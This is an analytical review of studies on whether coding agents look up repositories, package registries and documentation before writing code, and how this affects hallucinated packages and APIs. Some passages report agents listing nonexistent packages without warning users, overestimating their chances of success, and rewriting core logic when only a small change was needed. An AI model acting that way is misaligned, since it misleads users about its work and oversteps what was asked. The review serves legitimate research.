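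Both systems appear to have used Claude 3.5, since SWE-agent's number of tasks and success rate match Oderinwale's figures for that model. But Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the study gives the model for both systems only as "Claude-3.5". If Agentless used the later version, some of its lead could come from the model.

The result shows that giving a model more freedom to explore doesn't necessarily make it solve more tasks. But Agentless also looks through the repository and runs tests, so the result doesn't show that one pass is better. The comparison is also old. SWE-agent later solved 59.0% of its tasks with Claude 4, but there is no matching Agentless run with that model.

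Newer models also seem to explore differently. Oderinwale recorded whether an agent had searched or read anything before its first edit. SWE-agent had done neither in 75% of runs with GPT-4 and 54% with Claude 3.5, but in none with Claude 3.7 or Claude 4. Many of the first edits made without searching or reading were probably harmless. As described earlier, SWE-agent often began by creating a new script to reproduce the bug, which could count as an edit. The figures therefore don't measure how often an agent wrote a call in the project without having seen the definition.

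Oderinwale also reports that each model usually has a tipping point beyond which accessing more files is a sign of struggle rather than success, but gives no number for it. The accompanying graph shows how many files the agent changed rather than how many it opened, so it is only indirect evidence about reading. Claude 3.5 accessed the most files, averaging 2.41 per task compared with 1.66 to 1.90 for the other models, but its success rate was not correspondingly high.

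Across all the agents, the success rate also fell as runs got longer, from 45% for runs of up to ten steps to about 29% for runs of more than 60. This doesn't show that reading more files caused the failures, because a bug that is hard to locate makes an agent open more files and is also harder to fix. Stopping the agent earlier might therefore only make it fail sooner.

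## Does exploration help with packages and library versions outside the repository?

Searching the repository can show an agent which functions the project defines, but not whether a package exists if the project has never used it. To check that, the agent has to query a registry, search the web or look at an installed copy. The main test of hallucinated packages in coding agents is too weak to show how much such lookups help. In a related experiment, models that searched the web before naming a repository were right far more often than models that didn't. For code that must work with a particular version of a library, running the code helped more than searching the web.

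### What each lookup can show

The repository contains some information about outside packages. A requirements file lists the packages a project already uses, often with their versions, and an agent can copy a correct import from a neighbouring file. But `grep` is much less informative about a new package than about a project symbol, because searching for a real package the project has never used returns no matches, just like searching for an invented one.

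| Lookup | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry query | Whether a package with that name exists, and its releases | Whether it is the right package, and which functions it has |
| Web search | New packages and their documentation | Which version the project uses |
| Installed copy of the library | The exact functions and parameters available to the code | Packages that nobody has installed yet |

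A registry query has the problem described earlier for `cv2`, where the import name differs from the package name. A listed package also isn't necessarily safe. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that at least 23 package names suggested by the tested models had previously hosted malware, which the registries later removed. An agent could also check a name by trying to install the package, but *PackMonitor* warns that a malicious package may then run its code in the agent's environment, which makes this riskier than a query.

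An agent can't safely assume that a library call written for version 2.3 works in 2.4. Under a common convention called semantic versioning, only a new major version, such as 3.0 after 2.9, should break existing code, but Cipollone and colleagues note that libraries don't always follow it. In Python, the agent can run `help()` on the function to see its parameters in the installed version.

### Trend Micro's test of phantom packages

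In 2025, the security company Trend Micro published *Slopsquatting*, Park's report on a test of coding agents. Park first had eleven models write Python code for 100 web-development tasks without an agent. A model had written the tasks, with instructions to require several libraries created in the previous 12 months. Another model listed the packages that each solution needed, and Park counted the ones that did not exist but did not measure whether the code passed tests.

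Park then tried Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor had extra tools for reading library documentation, searching the web and breaking a problem into steps. Park says the coding agents reduced the hallucination rate by "roughly half", and Cursor with these tools had the lowest rate. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, a web article about the same test, repeats the claim. Both sources chart the counts for each task but don't give the overall rates behind the comparison.

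The choice of tasks makes the reduction hard to interpret. Park ran the agents by hand, and only on the ten tasks where the models without agents had hallucinated most. Some of those tasks probably ranked so high partly by chance, so the same models would probably have hallucinated fewer packages on a second attempt even without new tools, an effect called regression to the mean.

Its size depends on how consistent the results are from one run to the next. Let *m* be the average number of phantom packages per answer across all 100 tasks, and *x* the average for the ten worst. Let *k* be the share of the difference between them that would remain in a second run. The expected average for the ten worst tasks in the second run is

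*m* + *k*(*x* − *m*).

With invented values of *m* = 0.5, *x* = 2 and *k* = 0.8, the average falls from 2 to 1.7, a 15% drop, even with no improvement in the models. For the average to halve, *k* would have to be about 0.33. It was probably higher than that, because Park chose the tasks using results from eleven models, which should have averaged out much of the chance variation. Regression to the mean may therefore explain part of the reduction, but probably not all of it. Rerunning the original models on the same ten tasks would have shown how much it explains.

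The comparison also didn't hold the model fixed. The eleven models included small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano, while Cursor chose a model for each request and, according to Park, typically picked a premium one. Some of Cursor's advantage could come from better models.

Park's method may also have counted some real packages as phantom ones. The instructions for listing packages were to reduce each import to its top-level name. In one example, Park counts `opentelemetry` in GPT-4o's code as a hallucination, but it is a real module from the package `opentelemetry-api`. A published example from Claude Code lists `opentelemetry-api` itself, which avoids the problem. If such miscounts were common, the models without agents would look worse than they were.

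In the five examples of agent errors in Park's appendix, eight of the 11 phantom packages came from library names in the task itself, which is another problem with the test. One task asked for code using the "VulcanMind inference library" and PyWebSocketX. Neither was on PyPI, but Claude Code listed both as requirements. The agent hadn't made up these names, but it should have checked them and told the user that the libraries didn't seem to exist. In another example, Codex CLI listed four phantom packages, all based on names in the prompt, although Park writes in the summary that agents' errors fell to one or two names.

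Two of the other three, `serverless` and `serverless-python-requirements`, are npm packages that Cursor listed as Python requirements, so they count as phantom packages under *PackMonitor*'s definition. Only the third, `opentelemetry-instrumentation-litestar` from Claude Code, looks like an ordinary invented name based on a familiar pattern.

Some wrong packages also passed the check. One task specified a framework called Voila for sending messages over WebSockets, and Cursor listed `voila`. That package exists, but it turns Jupyter notebooks into web applications.

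None of Cursor's three extra tools, as Park describes them, looks up packages in a registry, although Park calls them live validation against a package index. Even with these tools, Cursor listed `graphitorm` and `morpher`, two nonexistent packages named in the prompt. The test therefore doesn't show how well an agent would do if it had to find every new package in PyPI before using it.

Trend Micro sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that phantom packages remain a threat. That might lead it to emphasize the errors that agents still make, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much agents help. The test's design is a more serious problem than its source, so the claimed reduction of half is not a reliable estimate of the benefit from exploration. The test does show that agents with web access can still list phantom packages, particularly when the user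 asks for a library that doesn't exist.

### Naming the right repository

Better evidence that lookups help comes from a similar error. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked models for the command to download a project from the code-hosting site GitHub. They gave only the project's name, so the model had to supply the account that owned it. Like a new package name, the owner is a fact the model must either recall from training or look up. A wrong owner is not a hallucinated API as defined here, because the error is in a web address and not in code.

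Without tools, six models gave the wrong repository 92.4% of the time for ten projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9% for five projects created between 2013 and 2018. Popularity may explain part of the difference, because the older projects each had more than 180,000 GitHub stars, while the recent ones had between about 8,000 and 51,000. However, the few recent projects that models got right were created before those models' official training cutoffs, which suggests that age also mattered.

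Spira and colleagues then tested several of the same models inside two coding assistants, Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI, which could search the web. The table shows the results for the recent projects.

| Model | No tools, % wrong | Assistant | Runs with a web search, % | In the assistant, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | Gemini CLI | 15 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | Cursor CLI | 59–99 | 1.5–8 |
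| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | Cursor CLI | 59–99 | 1.5–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3 | Cursor CLI | 73 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | Cursor CLI | 31 | 71.5 |

The ranges for the two GPT models also cover two newer Gemini models, because Spira and colleagues reported the four together. The error rates for the assistants include only runs in which the assistant named a repository. Gemini CLI did so in 57% of runs, so part of its improvement over the model alone could come from not answering.

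Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always right when it searched and always wrong when it didn't. The earlier formula, *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, with *p* = 31%, *a* = 0 and *b* = 100%, predicts an error rate of 69%. The measured average was 71.5%.

The earlier warning about comparing an agent's checked and unchecked answers matters less here. In further tests on Cursor CLI, three models named the wrong repository in 62 of 939 runs with a web search (6.6%) and 438 of 442 runs without one (99.1%). Models without tools had also got nearly all the recent projects wrong, so the searches are unlikely to have happened only for easy cases. The comparison is imperfect because the assistants were usually told to "clone" the project, while the models without tools had to print a command to clone it.

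The wording of a request can affect how often a model is wrong. When Spira and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to clone a project called librepods, the model never searched and was wrong every time. When they asked it to print the clone command instead, it searched in 80% of runs and was wrong in 20%. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with an error rate of 6% when told to clone the project and 90% when asked to print the command.

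Searching didn't always find the right project either. For antigravity-manager, models were wrong in about half the runs, even with a question-style prompt that worked well for most other projects. Spira and colleagues attribute this to another project with a similar name.

These error rates are probably much higher than those for ordinary package names. A package name often describes what the package does, while a GitHub account name may have nothing to do with the project. Newer models also had phantom package rates of only about 4% or 5% in the registry tests described earlier. But those tests used prompts from 2024 or earlier, so they don't measure how often models invent names when they need a package released after their training. A lookup should help most with these newer packages, for which searching the repository is least useful.

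### Calls that depend on the library version

Even when a package exists, code can fail because it uses a function or parameter from another version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 328 problems based on changes to 26 Python libraries, each specifying the version that the code must work with. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the tested models had probably seen them in training, and the difficulty was in choosing the call for the right version.

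The main measure was the share of solutions that passed hidden tests, not the number of hallucinated APIs. In one failed solution, GPT-4o mini used the `bw` parameter in a call to a plotting function in Seaborn 0.13.0. The test rejected the solution because the parameter was deprecated, meaning that the library's developers advised against using it. A deprecated parameter may still exist and work, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the model hallucinated an API.

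Misra and colleagues tried several ways of solving the same problems:

- In greedy decoding, the model answered once, choosing the most probable token at each step. This is the single-pass baseline.
- In self-debugging, the model received the error from a visible test and revised an answer that had failed.
- With retrieval, a program added three documents from a collection of API documentation.
- The agents could search the web. In one condition, they also had a sandbox, a separate environment where they could run code with the required library versions installed.
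- The coding assistants were commercial or open-source tools with access to the internet and a terminal.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The agent results are ranges across three search tools, and the assistant results are for runs that included the full problem statement. A dash means the main results don't include that combination.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Self-debugging | Retrieval | Agent, web search only | Agent, web search and sandbox | Coding assistants |
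|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 65.9 | 56.1 | – | – | Claude Code 48.8, Cline 44.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 63.4 | 58.5 | – | – | Goose 55.5, Cline 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 64.9 | – | 23.9–33.5 | 33.2–50.0 | Goose 36.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.1 | 62.5 | – | 44.1–46.5 | 44.4–49.8 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | – | 40.0–44.1 | 51.4–55.3 | – |

Web search alone didn't help. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same with it as in a single pass, and GPT-4o scored 16 to 25 points lower. Poor search results seem unlikely to explain such a large drop, so GPT-4o may also have had trouble with this agent's scaffold.

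Adding the sandbox improved scores for eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 7 to 14 points and GPT-4o's by 8 to 25. The gains could come from execution feedback. But the sandbox also had the right library versions, so an agent could use it to print a function's parameters before writing the call. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

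Claude Code solved the same share of problems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in one pass, even though it could have searched the web or run code. The two assistants using GPT-4.1 scored six or seven points higher than one pass. These gains are modest, since each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The scores don't show how often the assistants used their tools.

Retrieval raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about 7 points and GPT-4.1's by 10, even though the three retrieved documents included only about half of the relevant documentation on average. But the collection contained just 536 documents, all relevant to at least one of the problems. Retrieval would be harder with the full documentation for every version of these libraries.

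Self-debugging had the highest score for every model that also appears in another column, but it had the advantage of a visible test that Misra and colleagues wrote for each problem. A programmer often won't have a test for a new call. Some revisions also passed the visible test without solving the whole problem. After self-debugging, GPT-4.1 passed 76.8% of the visible tests but only 63.4% of the hidden ones. In a single pass, the two figures were almost equal.

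Some indirect evidence suggests that error messages helped models remove invalid parameters. Changes to arguments or attributes were the most common kind of change in the benchmark, and self-debugging reduced `TypeError` failures by 60% to 70%. This exception has other causes besides unknown parameters, so some of the fixed failures may not have been hallucinated APIs.

Misra and colleagues also measured how often a solution called all the APIs in the reference answer. For GPT-4.1, self-debugging raised this share from 46.8% to 48.3%, while retrieval raised it to 51.8%. The pattern was similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Documentation seems to have led models to the expected API more often, while error messages helped them find something that worked. This measure doesn't isolate invented names either, because it also counts a different but valid function as a miss.

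Cipollone and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind cover only a few hundred isolated changes because people must select them by hand. *GitChameleon 2.0* also tests short, self-contained problems whose prompts state the library version. In a real project, an agent would first have to find the version in a requirements file or the installed environment, so exploring the repository could matter more than it does in this benchmark.

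VersionExec, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), could test this more directly. It has 316 tasks that each run in two environments, one with older library versions and one with newer ones. Researchers could give an agent the same task in both environments without naming the version and see whether it changes its calls. But VersionExec scores the code by running tests, so they would have to count invented names separately.

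### Packages in agents' pull requests

In these experiments, researchers ask models for unfamiliar packages or set up conflicts between versions. In ordinary work, agents may rarely need a new package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests written by five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 29.5% added at least one library import, but only 1.3% (345) added a new dependency to the project's list.

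If those figures are right, agents mostly import packages that the project already uses or modules that come with the language. An agent can confirm the names of such packages in the repository and their functions in the installed copy. It would need a registry or the web for only a small share of its work.

But the 1.3% figure may be far too low. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) studied a larger selection from the same dataset and counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents. About 45% of these, or roughly 24,000, were additions, while Twist and Zhang found only 2,128 new dependencies. The larger sample included 33,596 agent pull requests and more programming languages, but that alone seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference.

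The TypeScript and JavaScript figures also look suspicious. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 pull requests in these languages, and those nine added more than ten each on average. This may be because their program mainly recognized dependencies in newly created projects and missed those added to an existing list.

Neither study checked whether the packages existed, so neither shows how often agents use nonexistent ones in practice. Twist and Zhang leave invented library names to future work. A natural next step would be to check package registries for the 3,988 different external libraries they identified in imports and the 1,119 in new dependencies. This would require matching import names to package names and excluding private packages, which public registries don't list.

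Even a very low rate of phantom packages would not prove that the agents rarely invent them, because an agent may correct a wrong name before submitting the pull request, or a programmer may fix the code or abandon the attempt. The dataset includes unaccepted pull requests, but only ones that an agent or user considered ready to submit. It is also limited to projects with more than 100 stars, which may have better tests and clearer dependency lists than most.

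Twist and Zhang found that 75% of the new dependencies in the pull requests specified a version, but an agent could have either looked that version up or remembered it from training. Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the versions agents added or updated had a publicly known security flaw at the time, compared with 1.64% for human programmers. A fixed release was already available for about 87% of the agents' flawed versions.

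When agents chose a vulnerable version, the nearest fix was in a later major version 36.8% of the time, compared with 12.9% for humans. We would expect this difference if agents often relied on old versions from their training data instead of checking the registry. But some projects may have needed an older version for compatibility, and the agents and humans worked on different tasks.

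## Do agents skip the lookup when they are confident?

Coding agents sometimes write code without opening documentation they could read with a single command. In one test, they did this more than half the time. It is much less clear that confidence is the reason, because none of the studies below recorded both what agents looked up and how confident the models were. The studies counted passed tests, file reads or correct answers, but not hallucinated APIs.

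### Reading before the first edit

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, which combined eight scaffolds with 14 models. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The study measured resolve rates and the order in which agents read, edited and tested code.

Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks. Across 19 agents, the rank correlation between first-edit timing and resolve rate was 0.68, where 1 means identical rankings. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.78. The agent with Claude 3 Opus typically started editing at once and solved 15.1% of the tasks. One of the two agents with Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average, and both solved more than 78%.

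Claude Opus 4.5 is also a much stronger model, and it would probably have written better code even if it had read no more than Claude 3 Opus did. Mehtiyev and Assunção controlled for such differences in two ways. They compared each agent's solved tasks with its failed ones, which holds the agent fixed while the difficulty varies. They also compared different agents on the same task, contrasting those that solved it with those that failed.

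Every agent took more steps on the tasks it failed, by 14% to 112%. But the pattern reversed when the comparison was limited to the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. On those, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Agents probably take longer on hard tasks, which they also fail more often, so their failed runs are longer overall.

Mehtiyev and Assunção report these controls only for run length. The correlations for early reading and early editing are based on overall averages for 19 agents, so they don't show that an agent would solve more tasks if it read more first. They are also imprecise with so few agents. If we treat the agents as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.68 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and the true uncertainty is greater because several share a model or a scaffold.

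The timing of the first edit is also a crude guide to whether an agent checked the names it used. In the running example, an agent could spend nine steps reading different parts of `server.py` and never open `settings.py`, where `read_settings` is defined. Another could find the function with one search and start editing at step two.

The study's program labeled every step, and one label, for an edit followed by an `ImportError`, could have been used to count some invented names. Mehtiyev and Assunção don't report how often this happened. The count would probably have been too low anyway, because editing a file doesn't normally run it. A bad import would usually cause an error only when the agent next ran a test or script, and that step would get a different label.

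Some of the failures had little to do with insufficient reading. There were 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though each needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. Its patches ran and passed its own tests, so invented names are an unlikely cause. In ten cases the agent misjudged which part of the design to change, for example by fixing the code that displayed a wrong value instead of the code that saved it.

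### Do agents read more when the task is harder?

An agent that looked things up only when unsure should read more on some tasks than on others. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared six agents on tasks that needed small and large patches, and found very little variation of this kind. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately whatever the size of the patch, while Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold always waited until about step 9.5. The share of steps that agents spent on testing hardly changed either. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that each agent follows a fixed strategy regardless of the task.

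This is weak evidence against the idea that confidence controls reading. Patch size is a poor guide to whether the names in a patch are familiar, since even a one-line fix may need an obscure function. Agents could also read for the same number of steps on every task but choose what to read based on which names they were unsure of.

The measure may also have missed some variation. The analysis covered the first ten steps, and these two agents were near opposite ends of that range. If Mehtiyev and Assunção stopped counting at ten, an agent that read for ten steps on easy tasks and twenty on hard ones would appear not to adapt.

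### Edit bias

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "edit bias" for a model's tendency to propose code changes before it understands how a repository works. In the paper's example, a user needs only a small configuration change, but the model rewrites part of the project's core logic.

Yang, Wu and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as SWE-bench make this tendency hard to see. Bug reports often include error messages and file names, so a model can go straight to the suspicious file without learning how the project fits together. RepoProbe instead uses questions from GitHub Discussions, where developers ask how a project works or how to do something with it. The agent answers in words and is scored on how many facts it covers from a checklist based on the accepted answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues report that edit bias accounts for a substantial fraction of the failures.

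Edit bias differs from skipping a lookup; a model can read many files and still propose an unnecessary rewrite, possibly one that contains only real names. The argument about bug reports is still relevant, because a report that includes an error message gives the agent an obvious file to open. A request to load the configuration at startup gives no such hint, so the agent has to notice for itself that it doesn't know the function's name. How agents read files on SWE-bench may therefore be a poor guide to what they do when a programmer asks for a new feature.

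### The fall in file reads in Claude Code

Evidence from ordinary programming work comes from a dispute about Claude Code in the spring of 2026. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub that the agent had become much worse at complex engineering since February. She included an analysis of her team's logs, which covered 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions. A blog post, VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, gives these figures from it:

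| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Research actions per change |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The logs also showed that, after quality declined, one in three edits changed a file the model had not read recently. At the time, Claude Code required the model to read a file before editing it, so the model had probably opened those files earlier in the session and was relying on what it had seen then.

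There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis itself, although counting reads and edits leaves less room for error than judging code quality. Second, the team changed how it worked. According to VibeCodeHQ, requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March while user prompts stayed about the same, partly because the team deliberately ran more sessions at once. Agents that work longer without a person may read and edit in different proportions even if the model is no worse.

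Laurenzo had suggested that the model was reasoning less, partly on the evidence that its reasoning had disappeared from the logs. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that Anthropic had only hidden the reasoning from view, but he also listed two changes that could have reduced it. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons before it acts. On March 3, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium.

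Later in April, Anthropic acknowledged that some of the complaints had a real cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults:

- The lower effort setting, which this account dates to March 4, was the wrong choice for many users.
- From March 26, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
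- On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to write less between tool calls, which lowered scores by 3% on one of its evaluations.

Anthropic had fixed or reversed all three by April 20. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) takes this to show that the software around the models was at fault, not the models.

The dates make it hard to attribute the fall in file reads to these faults. Laurenzo's figures end on March 23, before the second and third faults began. The lower effort setting may have contributed to the drop from 2.8 to 2.0 reads per edit, but it came too late to explain most of the earlier drop from 6.6 to 2.8. Adaptive thinking fits the timing of that earlier drop better, and so does Opus 4.6 itself, if the team switched to it when it came out. Anthropic lists neither as a fault and doesn't mention reads per edit.

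The episode suggests that the same product can read much less after a change of model or settings, even if its tools stay the same. The logs don't show how many more names it invented as a result, if any.

### Documentation that the agent didn't open

Vercel, the company that develops the web framework Next.js, ran a more controlled test of whether agents look things up. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes testing a coding agent on functions that were new in Next.js 16 and too recent to be in the models' training data, so the agent needed the documentation to be sure of getting them right.

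Vercel compared two ways of giving an agent documentation. The first was a skill, a package of instructions and documents that the agent can open when it decides they are relevant. The second was an index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the scaffold includes in the model's context at every step. The agent could use the index to find and open the full pages.

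The first column of results below gives the share of tasks that passed every check. The other columns give the shares that built, passed a linter and passed the tests.

| What the agent had | All checks, % | Build, % | Linter, % | Tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53 | 84 | 95 | 63 |
| Skill | 53 | 84 | 89 | 58 |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79 | 95 | 100 | 84 |
| Index always in context | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

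The agent didn't open the skill in 56% of cases where it wasn't told to. When told to, it used the skill more than 95% of the time, and the pass rate rose by 26 percentage points.

The test was probably small. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 19. If there were 19, the difference between 79% and 100% is four tasks. Vercel repeated tasks to reduce the effect of chance, but that doesn't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. Vercel also doesn't name the model.

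The results don't directly measure hallucinated APIs either. The build is the closest check, because a TypeScript project normally fails to build if it imports a function that the framework doesn't provide. Without documentation, 16% of tasks failed to build and 47% failed at least one check, so invented imports probably explain at most about a third of the failures. In many of the others, the agent may have used an older pattern that still exists or left out a necessary setting.

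It is also odd that having the skill made no difference at all to the pass rate, since the agent did open it in 44% of cases. With the instruction, use of about 95% came with a gain of 26 points. If the documentation had helped equally whenever the agent opened it, use of 44% should have produced a gain of

26 × 0.44 / 0.95 ≈ 12 points.

That is about two of the 19 tasks, so the lack of a gain could be due to chance. Or the agent may have opened the skill mainly on tasks it would have solved anyway.

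Vercel suggests that the index did better because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look things up. That is only partly true, because the eight-kilobyte index mostly told the agent where to find each page, and the agent still had to choose to open the pages. Vercel also added a sentence telling the agent to prefer the documentation to what it remembered from training, which could explain the perfect score as much as the index does. Some file names in the index may also have contained the names of the new functions, in which case the agent could have learned them without opening any pages.

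### Why non-use doesn't prove confidence

An agent may ignore documentation because the model is confident in its own guess. The model may also fail to recognise that the documentation applies to the task, perhaps because the skill's description is vague. Or it may have had little practice using skills during training and so continue with the more familiar actions of reading and editing files.

Vercel's test at least partly supports these other explanations. Telling the agent to open the skill raised its use from 44% to more than 95%, although the instruction contained no new information about Next.js and so shouldn't have changed how likely the model's guesses were to be right. The model may have been confident both times and simply obeyed the instruction, but then a single sentence was enough to make it open the skill despite its confidence.

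The GitHub experiment by Spira and colleagues, described earlier, is a clearer case. Rewording the request changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for the same project. The model lacked the same fact under either wording, so a difference in its knowledge can't explain the change.

A small piece of evidence from the Claude Code dispute points in the other direction. Cherny read five transcripts of bad sessions that users had sent in. He found that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up a version of the Stripe payment API, part of a commit identifier and a list of Linux packages. On turns with a lot of reasoning, it had been correct. He attributed the errors to adaptive thinking giving some turns too little reasoning.

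This could be a form of misplaced confidence, if the model skips its reasoning when a question looks easy. But there are only five transcripts, and users chose them because something had gone wrong. The model may also skip its reasoning on thousands of routine turns and get them right. Cherny doesn't say whether the model looked anything up on the turns he describes, or whether all the packages it listed were nonexistent. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off as a temporary fix. One user reported a large improvement, but another soon posted new sessions with similar problems.

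### When skipping a lookup does no harm

An agent can reasonably skip some lookups. Checking the definition of Python's `print` every time, for example, would waste time and money. Whether skipping leads to errors depends on whether the model is right about the names it is confident in.

Suppose a model has to write 100 calls and would get 20 of them wrong from memory. It looks up the 50 calls that it is least confident about, and a lookup always corrects an error. The number of errors left depends on where the 20 mistakes fall:

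| How confidence relates to mistakes | Mistakes among the 50 calls looked up | Mistakes among the 50 calls not looked up |
|---|---|---|
| The model is less confident about every mistake | 20, all corrected | 0 |
| Confidence is unrelated to mistakes | 10, all corrected | 10 |
| The model is often more confident when wrong | 5, all corrected | 15 |

In the top row, the agent does as well as one that looks up every call, with half the lookups. In the bottom row, it makes as many lookups as in the top row but still gets 15% of its calls wrong, more than if it had chosen the 50 calls to look up at random.

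The earlier formula for an agent's error rate was *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. In all three rows, the agent looks up half the names (*p* = 50%) and makes no errors after a lookup (*a* = 0). Only the error rate among unchecked calls, *b*, differs, at 0%, 20% and 30%. So the share of names an agent looks up isn't enough to tell whether it is careless.

### How well agents judge their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict their own success. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose patches average 107 lines across four files. A second agent with the same model then estimated the probability of success. In one condition it saw only the task and the repository, and in another it also saw the finished patch. The second agent could read and search the code but couldn't run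 it.

The study compared these estimates with whether the patches passed the benchmark's tests. The two columns on the right of the table show the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failing one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Actual success, % | Average estimate after seeing the patch, % | Separation before the attempt | Separation after seeing the patch |
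|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated their chances of success, but for deciding what to look up, the more serious problem is that their estimates poorly separated right answers from wrong ones. If a model were always 40 points too confident but still gave its right answers higher estimates, a developer could compensate by raising the confidence level below which the model must do a lookup. That wouldn't help if right and wrong answers got about the same estimates. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, which left almost no room to tell tasks apart.

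Suppose a model's confidence separated right API calls from wrong ones with a score of 0.62, GPT-5.2 Codex's best result on tasks without the adversarial prompt described below. If the confidence values for right and wrong calls follow bell curves of the same width, looking up the least confident half of the calls in the example would correct about 13 of the 20 mistakes. Looking up a random half would correct ten, so confidence this weak would help only a little.

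Models might be better at judging whether a single name is correct than whether a whole task will succeed, since a task can fail for many reasons unrelated to names. The confidence a model states when asked may also differ from the probabilities it assigns while writing code. The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Triggering retrieval when confidence was low helped with cloud APIs, but models sometimes invented packages even when they took the most probable token at each step.

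A plausible patch can hide an unchecked name, as one task in Kaddour and colleagues' study shows. The task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, one agent put the chance of success at 45% and noted that the main risk was not knowing the exact name of an internal Chromium setting without an outside reference. A second agent, which saw the finished patch, thought its logic seemed sound and raised the estimate to 82%. The patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether a wrong name caused the failure, but the first agent had identified the kind of fact that is worth looking up.

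This pattern could be a problem for an agent that writes a call first and considers checking it afterwards. Once a normal-looking line such as `settings.load_config(path)` is in the file, the agent may have less reason to question it than before it had settled on a function name. The experiment gives only limited support for this idea. For all three models, estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

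### Telling agents to read first

Many developers try to solve the problem with instructions. Anthropic's *Best practices* guide for Claude Code advises users to have the agent explore, then plan, then write code. It also recommends asking for evidence, such as test output, instead of accepting the agent's claim that the work succeeded. A programmer could apply the same idea to API names by asking the agent for the file and line that define each unfamiliar function it calls, which would be easy to check because a made-up function has no definition.

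Many scaffolds already include instructions of this kind. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the prompts that SWE-agent and OpenHands gave to Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent's prompt had only about 350 characters, but its first step was to find and read the relevant code. The OpenHands prompt had 5,602 characters and also began with exploration. The two agents did about the same amount of testing, and their resolve rates were 66.6% for SWE-agent and 70.4% for OpenHands. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were much further apart, at 33.6% for SWE-agent and 53.0% for OpenHands.

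Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that prompts matter less for stronger models. But the scaffolds differ in their tools as well as their prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the prompt alone. Both prompts also told Claude 4 Sonnet to read first, so the comparison can't show what the model would have done without that instruction.

Vercel's result, in which one instruction raised the pass rate by 26 points, need not conflict with this, because the two tests concern different kinds of reading. Stronger models usually open some project files without much prompting, since fixing a bug in existing code requires it. They may not habitually open separate documentation for an outside library. If so, instructions to look things up would help most with library symbols that are newer than the model's training data.

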